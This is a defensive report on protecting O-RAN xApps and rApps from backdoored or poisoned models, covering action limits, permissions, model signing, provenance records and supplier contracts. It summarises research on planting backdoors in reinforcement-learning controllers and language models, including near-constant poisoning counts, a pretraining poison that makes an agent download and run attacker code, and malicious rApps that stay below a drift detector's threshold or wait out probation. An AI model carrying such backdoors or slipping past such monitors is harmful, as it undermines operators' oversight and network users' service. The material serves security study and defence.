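TrojDRL controlled this xApp but failed in MalO-RAN, as reported by Lacava and colleagues. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | MalO-RAN | ORAN-DEFEND |
|---|---|---|
| Choices open to the xApp | 21 capacity allocations | Maintain or degrade service |
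| Training algorithm | Proximal policy optimisation | Deep Q-network |
| Poisoning | 0.5 to 25% of observations | Every step in about half of the episodes |
| Trigger | Two or three measurements set to fixed values | Changes to bitrate, error rate and transmission setting |
| TrojDRL's success | Below 1% on average | 100% with the unrestricted trigger |

The smaller number of actions is probably the main reason. A random choice between two actions is harmful half the time, so training includes many examples of the harmful action, and the poisoned reward only has to make it more attractive than one alternative. More poisoning is a less convincing explanation, because increasing the poisoned share didn't help TrojDRL in MalO-RAN. Neither team changed one factor at a time, so the comparison can't show which factor was responsible.

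The four attacks in the ORAN-DEFEND test are also more alike than they are in the original papers. The test's version of SleeperNets mixes two fixed rewards and leaves out the correction for future rewards that made the original effective. This matters little for judging the filter, because the trigger is the only part of an attack that reaches it, but the test shouldn't count as a replication of the original attacks.

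### Replacing the model's decision

A safeguard can also replace the model's chosen action while leaving the telemetry unchanged. *Plan2Cleanse* does this after its search has found a backdoor's trigger. During operation, it checks whether inputs fall within the regions around known triggers. If one does, it simulates a range of actions, including the one the model chose, and uses the action with the best predicted result.

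In the simulated O-RAN network, this defense kept average data rates above 11.5 gigabytes per second, even against the backdoors that responded least often to their trigger. A model without a backdoor averaged 12.1. Each decision took 50 simulated trials and an average of 26 milliseconds on a workstation with a graphics processor. This is fast enough for many xApps but too slow for one that must act within 10 milliseconds.

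The method needs a simulator of the network but no clean training data. It leaves the model's normal decisions alone, so its game scores didn't fall when there was no attack. Under attack in a simulated contest between human-like robots, the protected model won 53 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without protection. In a similar contest between four-legged robots, it won 31 per cent of the time, while a rival method that retrains the model reached 40 per cent. The method can't react to a trigger that the earlier search missed.

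### Bounds and a minimum capacity guarantee

An operator can limit the harm from an unknown trigger by restricting the decisions the network accepts. Simple range checks already exist for some decisions. Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, examined the open-source version of the non-real-time controller, whose rApps send policies to the near-real-time controller over the A1 interface. The controller checks that a policy has the required fields and that each value is within its permitted range. It doesn't compare the policy with earlier ones or with network conditions, so an rApp could lower a slice's guaranteed bitrate by 25 per cent and pass the check.

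Riggio then tested whether monitoring could catch what the range check misses. In an emulated network, a malicious rApp shifted its policy values by up to 20 per cent of their range. The detector measured how far the distribution of these values had moved from an honest rApp's and raised an alarm at 0.10 bits. A 5 per cent shift never triggered the alarm. A 10 per cent shift scored 0.09 bits over 50 policies and 0.31 over 200, so detecting it took 200 policies, or 3.3 minutes at one policy per second. The paper describes shifts below about 12 per cent as undetectable over any of these periods, but its result at 10 per cent contradicts this.

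The detector also examines each setting separately, so it would miss an attack that changes only the combination of settings, as Riggio acknowledges. A limit on the action itself works from the first harmful decision.

The slicing xApp in MalO-RAN divides 50 resource blocks among three slices. In the live test, the broadband slice dropped from about 30 blocks to 3. The other figures in this example are invented: the machine slice normally gets 12 blocks and the low-latency slice 8, and the operator guarantees at least 15 blocks to the broadband slice and 5 to each of the others.

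| Situation | Broadband | Machines | Low latency | Broadband capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 30 | 12 | 8 | None |
| Backdoor active, no guarantee | 3 | 42 | 5 | 90% |
| Backdoor active, with guarantee | 15 | 30 | 5 | 50% |

When the xApp proposes 3, 42 and 5, the network raises the broadband slice to its minimum and takes the missing 12 blocks from the machine slice. If a slice normally gets b blocks and its minimum is m, the largest share it can lose is

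(b − m) / b

For the broadband slice, this is (30 − 15) / 30 = 50 per cent, whatever the trigger. In the live test, losing 90 per cent of the blocks reduced throughput by 87 per cent, so losing half would probably cut throughput by about half. Users would notice, but most could keep working.

The guarantee makes allocation less flexible. The machine slice can have at most 50 − 15 − 5 = 30 blocks while the other slices need their minimums. If it genuinely needed 42, it would get 29 per cent fewer. Higher minimums reduce the possible harm but leave the xApp fewer blocks to allocate, and none if the minimums add up to 50. The check only compares and adjusts three numbers, so it should add negligible delay.

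When the network lends out guaranteed blocks that a slice isn't using, the base station should measure the slice's demand itself. If it relied on the shared data layer, an attacker with write access could make the broadband slice look idle and take away its guaranteed capacity. The limit must also sit outside the xApp, in the controller platform or the base station, where the supplier's code can't change it.

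Other decisions need different limits. One of the evasion attacks in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* degraded network performance by misleading a power-saving rApp. A rule against switching off a cell when its neighbours are nearly full could limit the damage from such an attack, provided the rule used load figures the attacker couldn't change. The operator could also limit how many phones a steering xApp moves per minute.

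### Permissions and isolation

The bounds apply to decisions, but an application can also do harm through the data it reads and writes. Riggio describes four ways an rApp can become a threat: a compromised supplier or onboarding process, misuse of the policies it is allowed to send, theft of telemetry, and movement from one application to others on the same controller. The attacker could be the vendor, an intruder in its build system, or someone who breaks into the controller's software or its administrative interface. A benign rApp with too many permissions is also a risk, because an attacker who takes it over gains those permissions.

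Under the principle of least privilege, each application gets only the access its task requires. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), a malicious xApp from an outside vendor changed another xApp's input in the shared database. Read-only access to the database would have blocked this attack. Restricting what an application can read also makes it harder for that application to copy another model.

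Riggio measured how limiting an rApp's access to data affects data theft, using emulated telemetry based on real drive tests. A malicious rApp with access to all telemetry could reconstruct a pattern of users' movements in 4.7 hours on average. With only load figures and handover records, it needed 14.3 hours, and with load figures alone, it couldn't do so within a day. The last result was inevitable because the reconstruction used handover data that the rApp couldn't read, but it shows why an energy-saving rApp shouldn't get handover records by default.

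Riggio estimates that checking permissions adds 2 to 10 milliseconds to each request. The delay would hardly affect an rApp that acts once a second, but it could use up all the time the fastest xApps have to respond. Maintaining the permissions may be a greater burden than enforcing them. Operators tend to grant broad access in a hurry and never review it. Riggio recommends a review at least every quarter.

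Isolation keeps a compromised application from reaching the others. The operator can block unapproved connections between applications, limit the operating-system functions each one can use, and avoid shared storage. It should also remove credentials that applications don't need. The container platform Kubernetes gives each application an access token by default, and Riggio describes how an intruder could use this token to find other rApps on the same controller.

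Isolation matters even if the permissions are correct. TrendAI's *Open RAN Attack of the xApps* describes two flaws in the near-real-time controller's software, one in access control and one in message handling, that an attacker could exploit from an xApp. Strict isolation may limit the damage from such flaws, though the operator still has to patch them. Riggio expects isolation to cause only a small loss of speed. The main effort is finding out which connections legitimate applications need, because blocking one by mistake can disrupt the network. Neither isolation nor permissions can stop a backdoored xApp from making a harmful decision it is permitted to make.

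### Conflicts, staged rollout, fallback and rollback

A conflict check compares applications' commands before the network carries them out and decides which should take priority. For example, an energy-saving rApp might try to switch off a cell just as a steering xApp moves phones into it. Riggio warns that a malicious rApp could send contradictory policies on purpose, or make the faster controller swing back and forth between settings. A conflict check could catch this, but not a backdoor in the only application that controls a given setting. The check also delays commands while the platform compares them, and it will sometimes block a useful change.

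A staged rollout limits how many customers a new model can affect at first. An operator with 1,000 cells might install an update in 10 of them, then in 100, and only then everywhere. If the model performs badly in the first stage, only 1 per cent of the cells are affected. Comparing them with similar cells on the old version also helps to show whether the model or a busy week caused the problem. However, a staged rollout takes longer, and most cells go without the update's improvements or security fixes until the last stage.

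Riggio proposes a related step for rApps, a monitored probation period in which the operator learns their normal behaviour. But a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared will pass probation and every stage of the rollout. In Riggio's example attack, the malicious code waits for a set time after installation for this reason.

A fallback takes over when the operator no longer trusts the model. For the slicing xApp, it could be a fixed split of 30, 12 and 8 blocks. This performs worse when demand changes, but it doesn't use the telemetry, so a false reading can't alter it. Knowing when to switch is difficult. ORAN-DEFEND's threshold flags 1 per cent of clean windows. At four windows per second, that is 3,456 false alerts a day, or one every 25 seconds if they are evenly spread. At that spacing, if each alert started a one-minute fallback, the xApp would never regain control.

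The operator could raise the threshold or wait for several alerts in a row. But consecutive windows share 19 of their 20 time steps, so one odd measurement can trigger several alerts in a row. An attacker could also trigger alerts deliberately to keep the network on the fixed split. That would waste capacity but probably do less harm than a working backdoor.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the model, which is quick if the operator keeps that version ready to run. But the earlier version may have the same backdoor, or a security flaw that the update fixed. None of the studies discussed here measured how well conflict checks, staged rollout, a fixed fallback or rollback work against a poisoned model, so the argument for using them depends on reasoning about what each one limits.

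Removing the faulty model may not be enough, either. Riggio describes how the non-real-time controller adjusts its models according to the results it observes. If a malicious rApp has distorted those results for weeks, the other models may have learned to make poor decisions and will keep making them after the rApp is gone. The operator would have to restore those models too, which is possible only if it knows which ones learned from data collected during the attack.

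## Tracing and proving where a model came from

After an attack, an operator can withdraw every affected model only if it knows what went into each one. A company that sells an xApp may have started from a model and a dataset that others produced, and a fault in either can reach the product without the company's knowledge.

### Inherited faults

Suppose the software company from the slicing example builds version 2 of its xApp on a downloaded base model and trains it further on a public telemetry dataset. The operator has a contract with the company, but not with the people who published the model or the data. If the base model has a backdoor, xApps that ten honest suppliers built on that model could all respond to the same trigger.

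Mayhoub and colleagues place the network's historical data in the SMO. An operator that trains its own models there can trace most of its measurements, but it still inherits any fault in a base model it downloads.

Further training weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 40 per cent, and the rate was 44 per cent after a round of reinforcement learning. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 81 per cent of the time. These figures may not apply to a small radio controller, but a supplier shouldn't assume that its own training has removed any backdoor from a base model.

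### How few poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models, including those that write rApps, learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model means a huge number of pages.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).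 The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. In the largest model's training text, those 250 made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text gave it no protection. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

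Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

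*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant comments on about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 documents into the corpus. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

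A more harmful behaviour takes far more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a language model that types commands on a computer download and run an attacker's program, by poisoning only the first stage of its training. In the strongest version, the trigger was a company's name in a file path and the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or roughly half a million documents. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, then produced the harmful command in 51 per cent of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 93 per cent of prompts. On clean prompts, the poisoned models performed as well as unpoisoned ones.

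With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one 4-billion-parameter configuration ranged from 3.8 to 20 per cent, so chance could explain much of the difference. It isn't clear that a constant number of documents suffices for this behaviour, and the 250 figure is best read as a result about simple behaviours.

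Adding clean data can strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the fine-tuning data, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of conversational prompts that mentioned Michael.

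Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, let a be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and b the part it attributes to the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data fix only the sum:

a + b = 1

Training then tends to link the behaviour to the task, so the behaviour stays confined to number lists. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, which gives a = 0 and therefore b = 1. The model now links the behaviour to the trigger wherever the trigger appears.

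The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. It also appeared in a small image classifier, where adding 9,000 clean digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 10 to 60 per cent. Nobody has tested it on telemetry, but an xApp supplier that mixes a public dataset with its own measurements combines data similarly. The supplier could train a trial model on the public dataset, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding its own clean data. A useful lineage record therefore has to cover the whole mixture.

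### Files that run code when opened

A model file can also be dangerous as soon as it is loaded, before the model makes any decisions. Many Python programs save models in the pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that start programs. If an operator loads a malicious pickle file inside an xApp, the attacker's code runs with that xApp's permissions. Testing the model's behaviour does not prevent this, because the tester has to load the file first.

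The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a short description of their names, types and dimensions. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), mentions that a buyer's policy might ban pickle files. Such a policy has to name the file that the xApp will load, because a model repository may offer the same model in both formats. Signing a pickle file doesn't make it safe, because a signature only confirms who signed the file, which can still contain dangerous instructions.

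### Signing a model step by step

A digital signature on a model starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the model's file. A hash made with the common SHA-256 method is 64 characters long, and changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different hash. No known computer can find another file with the same hash.

Version 2 of the slicing xApp might consist of a weights file, the program that runs it and a settings file that scales the telemetry. The supplier has to cover all of them. An attacker who halved the scale for the ambulance service's demand would change the xApp's decisions without touching a weight. The supplier computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes with the file names, and signs the list:

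h(i) = H(file i)

M = (name 1, h(1)), …, (name n, h(n))

σ = Sign(secret key, M)

The operator first decides whose signatures it accepts. It then uses the supplier's public key to check that σ is a valid signature on M, computes the hashes of the files it received, and compares them with the list. One mismatch is enough to reject the package. The operator should also reject any file that is not on the list, since otherwise an attacker could add files to the package.

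For signing models, CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The supplier signs a single list covering all the model's files. If each file were signed separately, the operator would have many signatures to match up, and someone could combine correctly signed files from different versions. The supplier can hash portions of very large files in parallel. The signature is a separate file, so the method works with any model format.

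The paper advises suppliers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. Operators should verify the model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. The second check catches changes to the stored file.

A supplier with a permanent signing key has to protect it for years. The OpenSSF format also accepts short-lived certificates from Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer proves its identity, for example by logging in to an account, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. A stolen old key is then of little use, but someone who takes over the account can obtain a new certificate.

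CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only for buyers who check the signature and refuse unsigned files. Even then, a distributor can withhold an update or deliver an old version with a known flaw, whose signature will still be valid.

### Bills of materials, build records and runtime attestation

A software bill of materials lists a product's libraries and their versions. For a model, it should also name the base model, the datasets and the training code, with a hash for each. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two common formats. If researchers find a backdoor in a public base model, an operator can search these lists to find every xApp built on that model within minutes. Without them, it has to ask each supplier. But a list contains only what the supplier chose to declare. A signature on the list proves who made the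 declaration, so anyone who discovers a false entry can hold the signer responsible.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a build system produced a file. The record lists the build system, the source code and other inputs, and the hash of the result. At level 1, a record must exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing its signing key. An operator that trusts the build service can use the record to confirm that the xApp came from the supplier's usual system and code.

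A model's provenance record doesn't cover training if the build system only packages weights that somebody trained earlier on another machine. A supplier could produce a similar record for the training run, with the dataset's hash among the inputs. The hash would identify the dataset but not show whether the data had been poisoned.

Runtime attestation covers the other end of the model's life. A security chip in the server keeps a running measurement m, and the system updates it with each file that it loads:

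m(new) = H(m(old), H(file))

The operator sends the server a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with m. If m matches the value the operator expects, the server loaded the approved files in the approved order. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The check could be useful for a satellite, where the operator can't inspect the machine. It normally measures files as they load, so it can miss a later change in memory. This check is called attestation, but the term can cause confusion because CoSAI mostly uses it for any signed claim about a model.

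| Record | What it proves if the signer is honest and its key is safe |
|---|---|
| Signature on the file list | These are the files that the supplier signed |
| Bill of materials | The supplier declared these components and datasets |
| SLSA build record | This build system produced the file from these inputs |
| Runtime attestation | This machine loaded these files |

### An assurance rubric for RIC applications

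An operator still has to decide how much of this evidence to demand. Chiu proposes a rubric for xApps and rApps that covers an application from build to update and pairs each threat with evidence the operator can check. The operator checks for a compromised build using a signed build record, build logs and the identity of the build system. It checks for excessive permissions at onboarding using the admission log and a comparison of the permissions requested with those approved. It checks network rules and audit logs for a running application, and looks for a signed file list, a rollout log and written authorisation for any return to an older version when the application is updated.

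The rubric has four levels:

| Level | Development practice | Bill of materials | Build and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ad hoc review | Not required | Unsigned or unverifiable files |
| 1 | Written policy and basic review | Standard format and a basic scan | Signed files with fixed version labels |
| 2 | Protected build and release systems | Approved components and monitoring | Controlled build with a verifiable record, roughly SLSA level 2 or higher |
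| 3 | Separate duties and hardened build machines | Documented handling of known flaws | Hardened build platform and protection against a return to old versions |

An application's overall level is the lowest of its three results. For example, an xApp with level 3 development practice, a level 3 bill of materials and a level 1 release process counts as level 1. The operator sets a minimum level for each environment. A simple checking program would compare the evidence with the operator's policy and accept the application, block it or pass it to a person.

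Chiu tested the rubric only on paper, with three scenarios: a tampered xApp update, a malicious package that the build system mistakes for an internal library, and an insider who grants an xApp too many permissions. In each case the rules led to a block, a rejection or a human review. Chiu chose both the attacks and the rules, so the exercise shows little more than that they fit together. Chiu did not build a working checker or measure delay, workload or agreement between reviewers, and leaves these to future work.

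Some of the recommended levels look too lenient. Chiu recommends at least level 1, and preferably level 2, against the malicious package. A basic scan compares libraries with lists of known flaws, so it will miss a package that an attacker has just written. The level 2 list of approved components is much more likely to stop it. Protection against rollback to old versions first appears at level 3, so a level 2 operator might accept an outdated xApp with a valid signature and a correct build record.

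The rubric lists models among the assets to protect, and Chiu writes that provenance should cover more than container images. But the rubric's threats start at the build stage, and none of them concerns training data.

### One xApp update and four attacks

Suppose the supplier releases version 2 of the slicing xApp with a signature, a bill of materials and a build record, and the operator checks all three. Four attackers want the ambulance service to lose its capacity.

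If an attacker alters the weights file in transit between the supplier and the operator, the file's hash no longer matches the signed list, so the operator rejects the package. The attacker can write a new list but can't sign it. If the attacker waits until after onboarding and changes the stored file, the check at loading or runtime attestation should catch the change.

An attacker who has stolen the supplier's signing key can build a backdoored version 2 of the model and sign the list of its hashes, so the signature check passes. Operators can still detect the fraud from the build record if the build service signs it with a different key, because the attacker can't produce a record from the supplier's usual system. A public log of signatures would also let the supplier notice one it never made, though perhaps only after operators had installed the file. The supplier then has to revoke the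 key, and operators must work out which earlier versions were signed with it before the theft.

In the third case, the attacker has taken over the build server and swaps the weights during packaging. The server records the correct source code and build system along with the hash of the altered file, and the supplier signs the result, so every record matches. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code during the build, and the company signed the product with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but it fits this case better.

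An earlier signature can reveal the swap. If the supplier signed the weights at the end of training on a separate machine, the hash in that signature will differ from the one in the package. The supplier could also repeat the packaging on a second build server and compare the results. A bill of materials would help only if it listed a component the attacker had added.

The last attacker poisons the training data from outside the company, through the factory's false reports of poor service. The company hashes the dataset correctly, trains the model on it, builds the package on a secure server and signs it with a safe key. The operator finds nothing wrong because all the provenance records are accurate.

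| Record | Altered in transit | Stolen signing key | Compromised build server | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the package | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Signature at the end of training | Catches changed weights | Catches it if the key is different | Catches changed weights if training ran elsewhere | Misses it |
| Build record | Catches it | Catches it if the build service has its own key | Usually misses it | Misses it |
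| Bill of materials | Catches it only if it includes file hashes | Usually misses it | Catches only a visible new component | Helps once somebody knows the dataset is bad |
| Runtime attestation | Catches changes made after onboarding | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Chiu's checker would accept the poisoned xApp even at level 3, according to its published rules. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. The format can carry further signed claims, such as a test score, and an independent laboratory could add its own. The reliability of such claims would depend on the behavioural tests behind them.

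The records become more useful once someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned. If the bill of materials identifies the dataset by its hash, the operator can find other xApps trained on it, and the supplier knows which data to remove.

### What suppliers already sign

Model signing is in commercial use outside telecoms. NVIDIA reports in CoSAI's paper, which one of its employees co-edited, that every NVIDIA model in its NGC catalogue has shipped with an OpenSSF signature since March 2025. It does not say how many customers verify the signatures. In September 2025, the OpenSSF software could sign a model's files, but support for signed provenance claims was planned for a later release.

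O-RAN onboarding already uses signatures and certificates. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* adds that an rApp must register its identity, roles and operational metadata. This registration would be a convenient place to keep the hashes of the rApp's base model and datasets. CoSAI expects companies with basic signatures to trade for some time with others that keep full lineage records. Operators will therefore often be unable to trace a model's history past the first supplier that kept no records.

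### Proof of training data

A dishonest supplier can name a clean dataset in its records and train on a poisoned one. To rule this out, researchers have proposed that the supplier keep a transcript of the whole training run. The supplier saves the weights at regular intervals, records which data it used in between and in what order, and commits to everything by publishing a hash. The buyer picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks whether it arrives at the next saved weights.

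If the supplier used undeclared data in k of n intervals and the buyer repeats m of them, the chance of missing the fraud is roughly

(1 − m/n)^k

If 10 of 1,000 intervals are bad, a buyer who repeats 100 has a 35 per cent chance of missing them all, and one who repeats 300 has a 3 per cent chance. The buyer could probably repeat the entire run for a controller as small as MalO-RAN's, but repeating even a tenth of the training for a large language model would cost more than most operators could justify.

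The buyer can't demand an exact match because different processors round numbers differently, so a patient supplier might hide small changes within the permitted error. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can also hide a backdoor in the random numbers while using the prescribed data and code. The buyer could guard against this by choosing the random generator's starting number.

A buyer without a transcript can test whether the model has memorised records from a particular dataset. A positive result suggests that the supplier used that dataset, but no test of this kind can show that the supplier used nothing else.

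Even a perfect transcript would not reveal the factory's false reports, because the supplier declared the dataset that contains them. Finding them requires examining the measurements, perhaps by comparing the factory's complaints with what the base stations recorded at the time. That requires access to the data, which may reveal where subscribers were and when, and which the supplier may regard as its most valuable property.

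## What operators and regulators can require of suppliers

A supplier that treats its training data as a trade secret will rarely let a customer inspect it unless a contract or law requires it to. Some of these requirements give the operator something it can check, while others only determine who pays after an incident.

### What a purchase contract can demand

The operator that buys the slicing xApp can demand a full bill of materials, but it has to trust that the supplier's list is complete unless somebody repeats the training. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* recommends that suppliers also provide benchmark datasets and a description of where the training data came from. The operator would run the benchmarks in a controlled environment and add its own hostile inputs. These tests can expose a model that performs worse than advertised, but a dishonest supplier will leave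 the trigger out of the benchmarks.

The same paper suggests watermarking, in which the supplier trains the model to give a set answer to certain secret inputs. Either party can later use those inputs to check whether somebody has replaced the model. A watermark is technically a harmless backdoor, so the contract should oblige the supplier to disclose the secret inputs and answers before delivery. Otherwise, a supplier caught with a hidden trigger could claim it was a watermark.

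Software licences often forbid customers to probe a product, so the operator needs written permission even to test a sealed binary. If the supplier won't release the weights, the two could agree to have an independent laboratory examine them in confidence. The operator can easily check that the supplier honours this term by arranging the test before paying.

An operator that has its own copy of the model can detect an unannounced change by comparing hashes. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the operator can send the same few thousand test inputs every day and compare the answers, but this misses changes that affect only other inputs.

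Notice of vulnerabilities is harder to enforce because the operator seldom knows when the supplier discovered a flaw, but early notice is still worth demanding. Suppose a supplier finds a backdoor trigger in its model and needs 30 days to retrain it, and the operator then tests the new version for nine days. If the supplier waits until the new version is ready to give notice, the operator runs the flawed model for a month without knowing about the trigger. If the supplier gives notice after one day, the operator could switch to a fixed split of capacity for the remaining 38 days.

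Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, a March 2026 paper written with its customer AT&T, cites repair deadlines set by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which allow at most 30 days for the most critical flaws. The directive behind that limit covers internet-facing systems of federal agencies, so an operator can hold a supplier to the same deadline only by putting it in the contract. A faulty model may take longer to repair than faulty code because the supplier has to find the bad data and retrain.

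Contracts usually cap the supplier's liability. If the cap is one year's fee of €200,000 and a failed network slice costs the operator €5 million, the supplier pays at most 4 per cent of the loss. The operator would also struggle to prove sabotage rather than an accidental defect, so payment should depend on what the model did, such as proposing an allocation below the agreed minimum.

Exit terms should let the operator keep its telemetry and run the old version while it changes supplier. The supplier can also deposit the weights and training code with an independent agent, who releases them if the supplier goes out of business. The deposit may be incomplete, so the operator should have someone rebuild the xApp from it once.

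| Demand | What the operator can check | What rests on the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|
| Training and data records | Hashes of the files it receives | That the list is complete |
| Access for testing | Whether the access works | For a hosted model, that the tested version is the one in service |
| Notice of vulnerabilities | Whether notice came before a public report | When the supplier first knew |
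| Notice of model changes | Hashes of delivered files, answers to fixed test inputs | That a hosted model has not changed in other ways |
| Repair times | The delivery date, and whether a known trigger still works | That retraining removed the cause |
| Liability | The cap and the insurance certificate | That it can pay more than its insurance covers |
| Exit | A trial rebuild or a trial change of supplier | That it has deleted the operator's data |

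### What operators say they ask for

Telenor has described its demands most concretely. In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, its global business security officer, Terje Jensen, says the company asks technology partners whether they use frontier AI models, which vulnerabilities the models are finding, and what this means for Telenor. It also wants to hear about a vulnerability before a patch exists, so it can take other measures, such as activating firewalls.

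These questions concern flaws that AI can find in a supplier's software. None of the requests Jensen lists is about how the supplier trained a model. Telenor has itself tested frontier models on software and found a number of vulnerabilities, not all critical or exploitable, so it has some basis for judging suppliers' answers.

AT&T describes a stricter routine in its paper with Ericsson. The vendor scans and tests its software before release, and the release notes list any problem it can't yet fix, with a repair plan and temporary protections. AT&T then runs its own scans, which it expects to find only the listed problems. It returns any others to the vendor, ideally for repair in the same release. Each step produces evidence about the code but not about the model's weights.

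Older operator demands concentrate on access. The Open RAN priorities that Deutsche Telekom publishes require the near-real-time controller to authenticate and authorise xApps.

The TM Forum, a telecom industry association, has announced a certification for trustworthy AI with Accenture, ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten operators. Guy Lupo, who leads its work on trustworthy AI, says operators should be able to show where a model came from and what data went into it. In a survey by the TM Forum and IBM, 72 per cent of operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 per cent could produce evidence that it was. Both organisations benefit from a wide gap between belief and evidence, because the TM Forum is promoting its certification and IBM sells AI services. Still, the gap is consistent with how little operators ask suppliers about training.

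### The 13 principles of ETSI EN 304 223

An operator that doesn't want to write its own terms can cite a standard, such as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which the European standards institute ETSI published in December 2025. It covers any AI system meant for real use, in any industry.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
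| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

ETSI assigns duties by role. The company that trained the slicing xApp is a developer, the mobile operator is a system operator, and whoever controls the training data is a data custodian. A mobile operator that trains the model further also becomes a developer. Within each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

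A developer that uses public training data shall document where the data came from, how it was obtained and how the model uses it. ETSI's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. The record should include at least the source and time of collection, which would let a supplier check whether its model was trained on a dataset later reported as poisoned. Developers shall also release hashes of the model components they pass on.

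An operator must assess the AI-specific risks of any outside component it uses. If it chooses a model that is poorly documented or secured, it must be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance by showing that no other supplier exists, and must add protective controls. It must also re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use.

Developers shall test what they release, and operators shall test again before deployment, with the developer's support. Both should use independent security testers.

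The difference between "shall" and "should" matters most where the operator depends on the supplier. The developer "shall" keep an audit trail, but only "should" make it available to the operator, share its test findings, and treat a major update as a new model that needs new tests. A supplier could refuse to do the last three and still meet every requirement. Operators can make these recommendations binding by including them in the purchase contract.

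ETSI also sets no minimum accuracy, attack size or number of tests. An operator could just replay recorded telemetry and claim to have re-run an evaluation.

### Whether the ETSI standard binds anyone

No law makes EN 304 223 compulsory. The Estonian standards body's page for it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones, but companies have no such duty. A supplier is bound only if it accepts the standard in a contract.

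A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity with the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by techUK, a trade association whose members include AI suppliers. techUK also says the UK government's voluntary code of practice will be aligned with the standard. Until an operator and a supplier agree on a method and an assessor, a claim of conformity means only that the supplier believes it conforms.

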